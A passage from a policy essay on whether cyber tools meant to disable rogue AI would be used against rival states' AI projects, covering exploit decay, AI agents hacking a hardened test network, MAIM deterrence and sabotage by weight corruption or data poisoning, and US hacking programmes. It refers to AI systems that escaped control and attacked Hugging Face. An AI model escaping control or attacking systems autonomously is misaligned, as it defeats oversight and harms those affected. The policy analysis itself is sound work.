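Much of this could be tested. Palisade has published the software for its experiment, so a government could let a model spread through a closed network of a few dozen machines and see how quickly a team could clear them, first by asking the "owners" and then by hacking. It could then repeat the test with a model instructed to resist. The tests would cost far less than building a hunter/killer AI and would replace the made-up removal rates above with measured ones, though they would not settle what would happen against a much more capable AI.

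## Would a tool built for rogue AI also work against a rival's AI project?

The main objection to offensive tools for rogue AI is that governments would use them against rivals. The size of this danger depends on how well a tool built for rogue deployments would work against a guarded national data centre. A tool for breaking into computers has several parts, and some would transfer much better than others.

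Two invented targets make this easier to judge. The first is a criminal hacking service run by a gang that has downloaded a capable model, hosts it on a dozen rented servers in a country that ignores foreign police, and charges other criminals to use it. The software and models needed for such a service already exist. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency thinks these attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking software with open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

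The other target is a cluster belonging to a laboratory that a rival state backs. It has tens of thousands of AI processors in a few purpose-built halls, round-the-clock security staff, and an internal network with few connections to the internet. The laboratory trains new models there and keeps backups elsewhere.

### Comparing the tool part by part

To find the criminal service, investigators might pose as customers, follow payments or trace internet traffic, and they would have to start again whenever the gang moved. Finding the cluster takes none of these skills, because it is a large building that draws a lot of power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how AI powers might deter each other, say that satellites can easily spot even undeclared data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Cold War states kept target lists of each other's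 airfields and missile silos, and considers data centres plausible targets too if they serve a military. But an attacker would not know which machines inside store the weights or which employees can log in to them, and experience of hunting gangs would not supply that knowledge.

The two targets differ most in how an intruder would get in. The gang takes orders from strangers through a website, rents its machines from a company that an agency could also hack, and probably pays nobody to watch for intruders. To get into the laboratory, an intruder would probably have to start with an employee's phone, a supplier or an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. But reading an engineer's messages would not give an intruder control of the cluster, and a state-backed laboratory may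 be more careful than most companies. Passwords stolen from the gang would not work on the laboratory, but an exploit for a program that both run might.

The commands for stopping an AI and deleting its weights would be much the same against a rogue AI or a rival's project. A gang that had downloaded its model could download it again. A rival laboratory's loss could last longer, because nobody else has a copy of an unreleased model, but only if the attacker also deleted the backups.

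A state that wanted to hold back a rival might prefer slower sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning the training data, corrupting the weights, or interfering with software that handles faulty chips. Training runs are unpredictable, so the laboratory's engineers might blame the damage on bad luck. These methods are useless against a gang that doesn't train models, so a team working only on criminal services would have no reason to develop them.

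An implant designed for the gang's servers would need to last only a few weeks. It would probably not last in the laboratory, where it might have to stay hidden for years, through software updates and hardware changes, while professionals searched for it.

An agency's means of controlling its implants would transfer best. These are relay computers that hide where commands come from, software for controlling many implants at once, a procedure for approving each step, and practised staff. They work against almost any target, which is partly why the Australian Signals Directorate's team could move from Islamic State to criminals. The main exception is a network with no internet connection, where commands might not get through during the operation, so the implant would have to carry its instructions with it.

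| Part of the tool | Criminal service on rented servers | State-backed laboratory's cluster | How much transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Trace traffic and payments, and repeat when the gang moves | Building already known, but attacker needs a map of the internal network | Little |
| Getting in | Website, hosting company or stolen passwords | Employees, suppliers or insiders, after long preparation | Exploits for common software, but not access |
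| Acting | Stop running copies and delete weights | Same commands, plus the backups; slow sabotage needs different code | Most of the deletion code |
| Staying in | Weeks, with little or no monitoring | Years, against professional defenders | Little |
| Commanding | Relays, control software, approvals and trained staff | The same, unless the network is isolated | Nearly all |

These ratings are judgements, since no government has published results against either kind of target. They also depend on which rogue deployments a government prepares for. An out-of-control AI that found and repaired flaws in its own servers would be harder to hack than the gang. Hacking it would take better exploits and stealthier implants, which would also be more useful against the laboratory.

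### How long does access last?

People who expect such a tool to be of little use against a rival's project can cite research on how quickly cyber capabilities lose their value. Max Smeets, who studies military hacking, argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons lose their ability to cause harm sooner than other weapons do. How soon depends on the flaw they exploit, how they reach the target, the payload (the code that produces the effect), the attacker and the defender. Even a password change can block the attacker's access.

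A stockpile of exploits could decay quickly. Suppose a break-in needs three exploits in sequence, and each has a 10% chance every month (an invented rate) of becoming useless because somebody repairs the flaw. After a year, each exploit has a 0.9¹² ≈ 28% chance of still working, and the chance that all three do is about 2%. If the agency had started with nine exploits, three alternatives for each step, its chance of getting in would be about 25%, assuming the repairs were independent of each other.

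The real rate is probably rising, because AI has made flaws easier to find and fix. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. The kernel is the core of the operating system that most AI servers run.

Access also takes time to prepare, and the work is specific to the target. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets 2018) cites an account of how they had spent months studying the networks and stealing operators' login details. Those logins would have been useless against a grid in another country. Smeets also points out that nobody can rate malicious code the way one rates a bomb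 by its explosive yield, because the harm the code does depends on what it hits.

However, an attacker can reuse an exploit, even on the same target, until the victim installs a repair. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists the steps this takes: the victim must detect the attack, find the flaw, work out how to recognise the weapon, and then write and install the repair. A stealthier weapon lasts longer.

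An agency with one excellent exploit and two possible targets would therefore have to choose between them. Using the exploit on a gang could reveal it before the agency needed it against the rival. Smeets suggests that cyberweapons' short life may help explain why states have used them much less than spying tools. The agency might keep its best exploits for the rival and attack the gang with ones it could spare. Money approved for disabling rogue AI would then mostly have bought weapons for use against the rival.

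Short shelf life also affects the two missions differently. A rival's cluster stays in the same place for years, so an agency can begin working on access today, but it can't prepare access to a server that a gang hasn't rented yet. To respond to a rogue deployment within days, it would need methods that work on machines it has never seen, and those methods are also the most likely to work on the rival's laboratory. A tool that works on only one target would be the least dangerous to own, but the agency would rarely have the right one ready in an emergency.

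The research on shelf life shows that a government would have to keep replacing its tools for rogue AI, not that those tools would fail against rivals. Smeets concludes that the need to replace tools benefits great powers, presumably because they can afford it. The staff and budget outlast any particular tool, and a government can redirect them to a new target fairly easily.

### Shared parts, and AI that finds its own way in

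An exploit built for rogue AI could also work against a rival's AI project, because the two may share software. Few companies can make the chips that run leading models, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and each make of chip needs its own driver software. Many operators use the same free programs to load a model and answer requests, and cloud companies manage thousands of customers' machines with the same software.

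How much software they share would vary. A laboratory using Nvidia chips needs Nvidia's drivers, as the gang probably does, but a Chinese laboratory using Huawei chips does not. Large laboratories also rewrite a lot of their software. A shared flaw helps only an intruder who can reach the faulty program, and in a guarded cluster that may require getting past several other defences.

AI systems that look for new flaws as they go could make this overlap much less important. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network the institute has built in every run they completed.

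Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted weakness for models to find. It had separate sections for office work, management and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated software protecting the machines. Each model started on a connected machine with no login for the company's Windows systems and had to gain administrator control of those in the research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the researchers gave the agents this goal and nothing else.

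GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July escape, failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI reported that the best result on a small, weakly defended network in April was Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts.

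Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards against hacking were off, but this matters little here because a government could presumably get a version without them. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems had no updates from September onwards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

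Two other conditions matter more for a national laboratory. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. A laboratory's security staff could disconnect a machine partway through a 15-hour intrusion. The simulated router was also misconfigured, so the models could pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer computers they should have had to break into first. Operators of a guarded cluster put much of their effort into this outer barrier, and the test provides little evidence of whether the models could have crossed it.

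The results could also understate what a state could do. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent might improve the agent's performance. At the median cost per run, a hundred practice runs on a copy of the target would come to $16,800, although building an accurate copy would cost far more.

Other tests suggest that the best-defended systems are still very hard for AI to break into. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. In real incidents, AI systems have mostly exploited carelessness. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic,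 OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A gang is likely to leave credentials exposed, but a national laboratory is presumably more careful.

Even with these reservations, AI agents change the rating for getting in more than any other part of the comparison. A government could use the same agent against the gang and the laboratory by changing only its instructions, though it would fail more often against the laboratory. OpenAI gives its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", partly for this kind of generality. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI says its own results support it.

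Both Astra models are general-purpose systems that OpenAI developed for its own reasons. A government allowed to use one without safeguards would already have much of what it needed to break into a target's systems. To act against rogue AI, it would still have to build the deletion code, relays and approval procedures, and the table suggests that these would transfer well to use against a rival's AI project.

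### From an AI that has escaped to one that might

A rival's laboratory could lose control of an AI, and a tool for stopping that AI would have to work on the laboratory's cluster. The two columns of the table would then describe the same target. A government preparing for this case would be preparing to break into a rival's AI project. It could promise not to do so until the AI was out of control, but *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to act sooner.

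Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project when they believe it poses an unacceptable risk to their survival. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival that built one could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, or endanger every state, including itself, if it lost control. They want states to develop more cyberattacks for sabotage so that they can avoid bombing data centres.

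Applied to rogue AI, the reasoning could run like this:

1. A state may disable an out-of-control AI that nobody else will stop.
2. Once a powerful AI is out of control, stopping it may be impossible.
3. The state should therefore act while the operators are still in control.
4. A project that races ahead of its safeguards will probably lose control.
5. The state may therefore disable the AI of a rival that is racing.

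Hendrycks and colleagues support the second and fourth steps, though they do not set out the argument this way because they are arguing for deterrence between states rather than for an emergency service. They write that if one powerful system gets loose, people may never regain control. They also think a state is likely to lose control if it rushes into "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people and design their own successors.

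The AI in the last step is not a rogue deployment, because its operators are entitled to run it and can still switch it off, even though each step sounds reasonable. The government would also have only a forecast about a secret project in a hostile country, whereas an AI that has already escaped leaves victims and logs, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The forecast would not need to be very alarming. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project escapes control and kills everyone, about 8 billion people. Suppose that sabotage would certainly prevent this but carried a 1% risk of a war that killed 100 million, which is 1 million deaths on average. Sabotage would then save lives on average if

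p × 8 billion > 1 million,

or whenever *p* is above 1 in 8,000. If sabotage removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be 1 in 800. These inputs are invented, and the sum ignores the possibility that sabotage would make the rival hurry or hide its work, which could raise *p*. It still shows the difficulty. When the feared loss is this large, a government can justify an attack with a probability far too small for anyone to measure.

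Hendrycks and colleagues want the world to tolerate only about a three-in-a-million risk of losing control of AI, which was the physicist Arthur Compton's limit for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They intend this as a standard for developers, not as a trigger for sabotage. But probably no advanced AI project could prove that it met the standard, so a government that wanted to sabotage a rival's project could always cite it as a reason.

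In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because they too would be in danger if it lost control. This shows that fear of losing control is more than a cover for rivalry. They also doubt that military hackers need much of an excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, since that is already their job.

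Swapping the countries tests the point about allies. In the summer of 2026, the clearest evidence of a leading developer losing control of its AI concerned OpenAI. By the reasoning above, China would have had better grounds for sabotaging OpenAI than the United States had for sabotaging any Chinese laboratory, and it is hard to imagine American officials accepting that argument. The response in Washington was to propose laws. A state can't regulate a foreign rival, so the cases do differ, but in who owns the AI rather than in how likely it is to escape.

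In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons why a state may struggle to decide when to attack a rival's AI project. AI development has no unmistakable event like a missile launch, so a rival could advance in small stages without creating a clear moment to act. Even if the work is visible, outsiders may find it too hard to judge how dangerous the AI is. A reply beneath the article, apparently from a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that states have an incentive to cripple a rival's project if they perceive a high risk of losing control. Under that standard, a state could attack because it wrongly believed the risk was high.

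Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable red line. They say that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation entirely by themselves, and that most projections give rivals months or years to respond. This red line would at least spare most data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even this line is "quite fuzzy and continuous", since companies automate their research gradually. He also lists a counterargument, which Hendrycks and Khoja make in a different form, that a vague threat can still deter. For example, Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets.

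A rival unsure which AI projects a government would disable might well slow down. But vague limits also give more discretion to the agency that holds the tools. A court or a minister can check whether an AI system is already out of control. If the agency's orders also cover systems that might get out of control, the agency decides based on its own forecast, and almost any advanced project abroad could qualify.

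Delaney sees little difference, for a saboteur, between an AI escaping human control and a rival using it to dominate. He estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, and one reason he lists is that a misaligned system might take over both countries. A government that feared both outcomes would not need to decide which it was preventing. It could describe the same operation as stopping a rogue AI or as stopping a rival, whichever its laws allowed.

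Mutual sabotage also conflicts with preventing rogue deployments. Delaney notes that a supporter of mutual sabotage might advise against giving AI companies the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch their projects and cyberattacks on them remain effective. Weak security also makes it easier for criminals to steal the weights and run them. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from criminals and terrorists, so they presumably want defences that stop gangs but not states. The Zero Energy results suggest that the gap in hacking ability between gangs and states may not last, because a gang that obtained a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could spend a few hundred dollars to attempt intrusions that used to require a state's hackers.

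## Do powers granted against criminals and accidents widen to other targets?

An agency that can break into a rival's AI laboratory still needs permission to do it. Officials can widen that permission without changing the tool, by stretching the definition of a permitted target, giving the power to more people, or moving the tool from a programme with tight rules to one with loose rules.

Outsiders can study an American programme against online crime more closely than any other case, because the White House published most of the programme's rules. It authorises intrusions abroad against private groups, roughly the power that advocates of offensive tools want to use against AI run by criminals.

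### The August 2026 memorandum

In March 2026 President Trump issued a national cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", according to *White House Establishes Program*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Executive Order 14390, of 6 March, told federal agencies to act against cybercrime and fraud. On 12 August Trump signed a National Security Presidential Memorandum. *Cyber Offensive*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, traces the memorandum to both the strategy and the order.

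The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. In a "cyber surveillance operation", a company enters a system without the owner's permission and tries to stay hidden, mainly to collect information, which can include information for a later attack. A "cyber effects operation" manipulates, disrupts or destroys computers, the equipment they control, or the data on them, so deleting model weights would count as one.

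The National Coordination Center runs the programme under two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company must first pass vetting and sign a contract with one of these departments. It can then make commercial deals with other businesses and public agencies, which tell it about threats, and it can propose operations to the centre. The company cannot carry out an operation until the directors have reviewed the proposal and approved it in writing.

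The departments cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. A company that goes beyond its approved operation, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report the mistake. The memorandum also lets the departments require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

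The centre must evaluate each company at least once a year. The directors must also report on the whole programme within 180 days and every year after that, but only to the homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, who are both White House officials. The published text does not require a report to Congress or to any independent body. It gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October, to write detailed procedures. Those procedures must follow a classified annex on how to make sure that operations hit only criminal groups.

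### Who counts as a criminal group?

The programme's targets are "Cyber-Enabled Transnational Criminal Organizations", a term defined to cover much more than gangs. It includes any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime against the US government, a US person or US interests, unless the group is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". The memorandum does not define "cyber-enabled crime". Crime does not have to be the group's purpose, and nobody in the group has to have been charged or convicted.

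Officials who are unsure whether a group has links to a state must assume it is independent, "unless clear intelligence exists establishing such connection", so doubt makes a group easier to target.

It is also often unclear whether a hacker is a criminal or works for a state. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Russian gangs and state hackers overlap extensively, that North Korean state hackers commit crimes to evade sanctions, and that some Chinese hackers moonlight as criminals. Telling them apart could take months.

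The presumption determines which mistake the government will make more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies propose 100 groups, 20 of them run by states, and that clear intelligence exists for half the groups of each kind. Under the memorandum's presumption, officials would wrongly treat ten state-run groups as criminals. Under the opposite presumption, they would wrongly spare 40 criminal groups. Hitting the ten state-run groups may look like the smaller error if the aim is to reduce fraud, but if one of them is a laboratory that a nuclear-armed state regards as a national asset, hitting it could do more harm than sparing all 40 criminal groups.

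The memorandum's exclusion covers only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, so a group that a government funds, protects or partly directs can still be a target. CSIS overstates the exclusion when it describes the memorandum as expressly forbidding operations against state-associated groups.

### Could the programme target a foreign AI company?

A privately owned Chinese AI company might open thousands of accounts with an American developer under false names, collect millions of answers from the developer's model, and train a cheaper model on them, a technique called distillation. The developer might also accuse the company of stealing internal data. In an announcement of 8 September 2026 on its *News & Highlights* page, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, joined others in warning that China-based AI companies were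 already distilling leading American models.

Applying the memorandum to this case is a matter of interpretation, since its text does not mention AI companies or AI at all.

The company would probably qualify as a target. It is a foreign group, and the developer is a US person, a term that includes American corporations. It is less clear whether the company has committed a crime. Breaking a website's terms of use is usually a matter for a civil lawsuit, but prosecutors might call the fake accounts fraud, and stealing trade secrets is a crime. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) includes economic espionage in a list of common examples of cyber-enabled crime, though the memorandum itself contains no such list. The company makes its own decisions, so the Chinese government does not wholly direct it, and the presumption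 would settle any doubt.

The same reasoning gives different answers for other AI systems.

| Possible target | Foreign group? | Cyber-enabled crime against Americans? | Free of full state control? | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang abroad using a downloaded model to extort US hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private AI company accused of copying a US model | Yes | Arguable | Yes, by presumption | Probably |
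| Laboratory that a foreign state partly funds | Yes | Only if accused of a crime | Yes, by presumption | If accused of a crime |
| Laboratory inside a foreign ministry | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| AI that has escaped from a US company and that nobody controls | No | Unclear, since no person intends it | Yes | Probably not |

The programme fits a rival's AI company better than it fits an out-of-control AI. An AI that nobody controls is hardly a "foreign group", and many of the machines it runs on might belong to innocent people. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American hospitals, officials in a hurry might get around these problems by treating the laboratory itself as the criminal group, even though it had not intended the attack.

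Several things could stop an operation against the company accused of copying the model, but most of them depend on someone's discretion. The two directors could refuse. The procedures must include checks for conflicts with other departments' work, and the State Department would presumably object to hacking a well-known Chinese firm. The memorandum requires operations to respect America's international obligations, though governments disagree about when an intrusion breaks international law. The classified annex might rule out such targets. A participating company with staff or customers in China might not want the job.

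The ban on lethal operations would probably not help, because deleting a model is unlikely to hurt anyone. The Chinese company also could not sue the government for breaking the memorandum's rules, because the memorandum creates no rights that an outsider can enforce in court.

The American developer could also start the process by giving its evidence to a participating company under a commercial agreement. That company could then propose the operation, and the directors would be deciding whether to hack a foreign firm based on evidence from that firm's competitor.

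### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters point to the scale of cyber-enabled crime. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to it in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), whose main examples are ransomware, phishing, sextortion and impersonation scams. CSIS says that some large companies have intelligence comparable to a state's and are eager to hit back, and that the government already buys tools and access from contractors.

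CSIS also expects the programme to strengthen the United States against China, by bringing smaller firms into the market for offensive tools, and to send "important signals to state adversaries". Opponents of offensive tools fear that practice against criminals will build a capability for use against states, but CSIS sees much the same effect as an advantage.

Lawyers and security specialists were more sceptical at a webinar on 24 August, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, stressed that the memorandum creates no new legal powers and cannot override the main American law against hacking. But he found no clear limit on which crimes it covers. Asked whether the programme could be used to spy on foreign groups trying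 to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

Another panellist, Jason Kikta, thought that the memorandum protects Americans from accidental targeting but not from deliberate targeting. This seems a little harsh, because a separate clause requires the Justice Department to review any activity directed at a US person and make sure it has the necessary authorisation, from a judge or otherwise.

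CSIS worries that the hacking programme could extend to drug cartels. The administration includes Mexican cartels among transnational criminal organisations and calls them "narco-terrorists", and some cartels use malware and cryptocurrency. According to CSIS, many specialists already think the "narco-terrorism" label has expanded national security powers too far and led to deaths and lawsuits. If officials apply the label to the hacking programme too, its targets will include groups whose main business is not cybercrime.

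The programme may also be too weak to widen very far. Kikta called it "all flash, no bang", and Bailey said companies would take on a lot of risk without much protection, partly because the US government cannot shield them from foreign courts. If capable firms stay away, the centre may struggle to carry out even the operations it was meant for.

### The Army's agents and the NSA's use of Mythos

American military and intelligence agencies do not need a broad definition of crime to hack foreign states, but their recent AI projects show how they justify hacking tools and how quickly a tool can be put to a new use.

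ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's programme for AI hacking agents, is further along than its early documents suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that the Army and a partner organisation received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October, without naming the company. In their slides, the organisers planned a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That date has probably slipped, because the contract was still to come in October. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, found it unclear whether the Army had a working tool yet.

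A public description of the project requires the tool to "operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems not connected to other networks. In one example from the slides, the software reaches a laptop and makes tailored copies of itself for an iPad and two desktop computers on the same network. According to Bot Mutiny, a document for contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

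Such an agent could also hit targets nobody approved. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that an agent might travel through an American water utility because an adversary had set up its control servers there, and take down the utility as well. Better rules about targets would not prevent this if the agent chose its own route.

Commanders have given assurances about human control. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that US Cyber Command was testing different levels of oversight but had ruled out fully autonomous deployment. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* quoted Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the Army's cyber force, as saying that "right now, today" no agents were taking risks on their own. The ECHOTRIBBLE requirement does not contradict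 these assurances, because "minimal" oversight still involves some human control. But both assurances describe current policy, which commanders could change without a new law.

The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model is a clearer example of widening use. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it is so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and offered it to selected institutions to help them build defences. The NSA was reportedly one of the first 40 or so organisations to get it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency tried the model on its own systems, looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive operations.

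By June Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes an August New York Times report that the NSA was also using Mythos to look for weak points in Russia and North Korea.

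This happened without any change to the NSA's mandate. Spying on foreign networks was already its job, and the defensive purpose came from Anthropic's offer. A tool for disabling rogue AI could likewise be used against rival states if it belonged to an agency that already had authority to hack them.

None of these programmes has rogue AI as its publicly stated purpose. The August memorandum and its fact sheet are about scams and extortion. The published extracts from the Army's documents mention "threats" and "targets" but don't specify whether an AI could be one, and press accounts of the NSA's work are about hostile states. The closest thing to an exception is an Army request for AI agents that would detect and respond to intruders in its own networks. According to DefenseScoop, an Army official discussed the Hugging Face attack in connection with this request, but that is an argument for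 better defence rather than for offensive tools.

The public record shows no case of a government building an offensive tool to stop rogue AI and later turning it on a rival, so any estimate of how likely this is has to rely on similar cases. The record also suggests that American agencies do not need rogue AI as a reason to build offensive tools. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reported in September that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI.

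### How a mandate widens

The simplest way for these powers to widen is through a loose definition, because an agency that can interpret an existing term more broadly doesn't need a new law. In a mandate against rogue AI, that term is most likely to be "control". A government could describe a rival's AI as out of control because the laboratory had tested it badly or could not explain its behaviour, which is true to some degree of every leading model. The category of criminally operated AI could also grow without a change to the mandate. If Congress made it a crime to train very large models without a licence, a foreign laboratory that did so might then count as a criminal operator, depending on how far the law applied abroad.

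Officials could widen these powers by amending a classified annex, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Some secrecy is justified because a gang that knew the exact targeting rules could change its operations to avoid meeting them. The annex could also be stricter than the published text, but a rival government has no reason to assume so.

Shared staff and budgets are probably the strongest pressure to widen powers granted against rogue AI. The National Coordination Center came out of a January 2025 executive order on immigration, "Protecting the American People Against Invasion", and nineteen months later it was in charge of a hacking programme. A team that waits for rogue AI may have little to do for years. Its managers will have to defend its budget, and its best people will want real work. Lending them to a military operation would solve both problems. Private contractors that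 earn money from operations also have a commercial reason to propose more of them.

Urgency weakens the checks meant to keep these powers from widening. At the August webinar, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said that he wanted more operations without companies disrupting the government's own cases, but did not see how the programme could achieve both. Coordinating with the government takes up the time that using private companies was supposed to save. An AI that was copying itself every hour would give officials a much better excuse to skip that coordination than a ransomware gang does. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models without a review by other agencies, even though there was no such emergency.

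Some of these pressures lead agencies towards criminals rather than states, as when Cyber Command attacked TrickBot and the Australian agency turned from Islamic State to criminals. These cases show that agencies look for new uses for people and tools they already have. They don't prove that an agency would use those tools on a rival state, which is more dangerous than using them on weaker targets like these.

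### Limits that have held

The FBI's warrants for cleaning hacked computers are the best counterexample, although the range of opponents did widen to include Chinese state hackers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*, reports another operation in August 2026, against tools that hackers had used to target NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, among others.

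The FBI's power changed little in the Exchange, KV botnet and PlugX operations. The FBI used its warrants to clean computers in the United States and did not use them to damage the hackers' own institutions in China. One likely reason is that it had to explain each operation to a judge, who could refuse. The Justice Department also announced these operations, although the public would not know about any others it kept secret.

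The August memorandum is narrower than the March strategy behind it. The strategy's "adversary networks" could have included those of hostile governments. Under the memorandum, participating companies may not target groups that a foreign government wholly directs, and the directors may not approve operations likely to kill.

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic stretched export controls to cover AI models, but officials withdrew it within three weeks, after public objections and a lawsuit. If American hackers secretly sabotaged a foreign laboratory, it would have a much harder time getting the operation reversed, because it might not know who was responsible or even that it had been sabotaged.

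Limits on the NSA's use of Mythos are less encouraging. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that some of the agency had lost the newest version. By August, according to Antipov, the NSA had permission to use various versions experimentally, and a former senior official had called giving up Mythos completely "unilateral disarmament".

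Anthropic had also sought guarantees that the military would not use its government product, Claude for Government, for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The military says it has since replaced almost all of Claude for Government with other advanced models, so one supplier's conditions may only change which company gets the contract.

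## How would rival governments read such a capability?

A rival government cannot see the classified annex that limits an American hacking programme. If its security staff found an American tool in their network, they would have to guess its purpose, and a tool for stopping rogue AI would look much like one for sabotage. Owning such a tool could therefore make the United States less safe if the rival responded by preparing its own attacks.

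### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. People can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states often have no such option. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

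Two states that both want peace can still arm against each other. Jervis thinks they are especially likely to misread each other because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A state that sees itself as harmless can't think of an innocent reason for its neighbour to arm, so it arms faster.

The security dilemma is much milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which Jervis says "comes close to abolishing it". A fort is plainly defensive because it can't cross a border. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Many weapons fall in between, such as tanks, which can lead an invasion or stop one.

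Rival governments would see a shutdown switch that a government installs in its own data centres as defensive, but a hacking tool for rogue AI would look more like a concealed weapon. It works inside other people's computers, and its owner has to keep it secret because software makers would repair the flaw it exploits. The owner may sincerely want it only for emergencies, but rivals couldn't tell that from the tool itself.

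A state's reaction would also depend on how much it could lose in a surprise attack. Jervis argues that a state that can survive such an attack can wait to see what its rival does, while a more vulnerable state may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. A laboratory with good offline backups could lose every copy of a model on its cluster and carry on, so its government could investigate an implant fairly calmly. A government that thought losing one model would mean losing the AI race might retaliate before it finished investigating.

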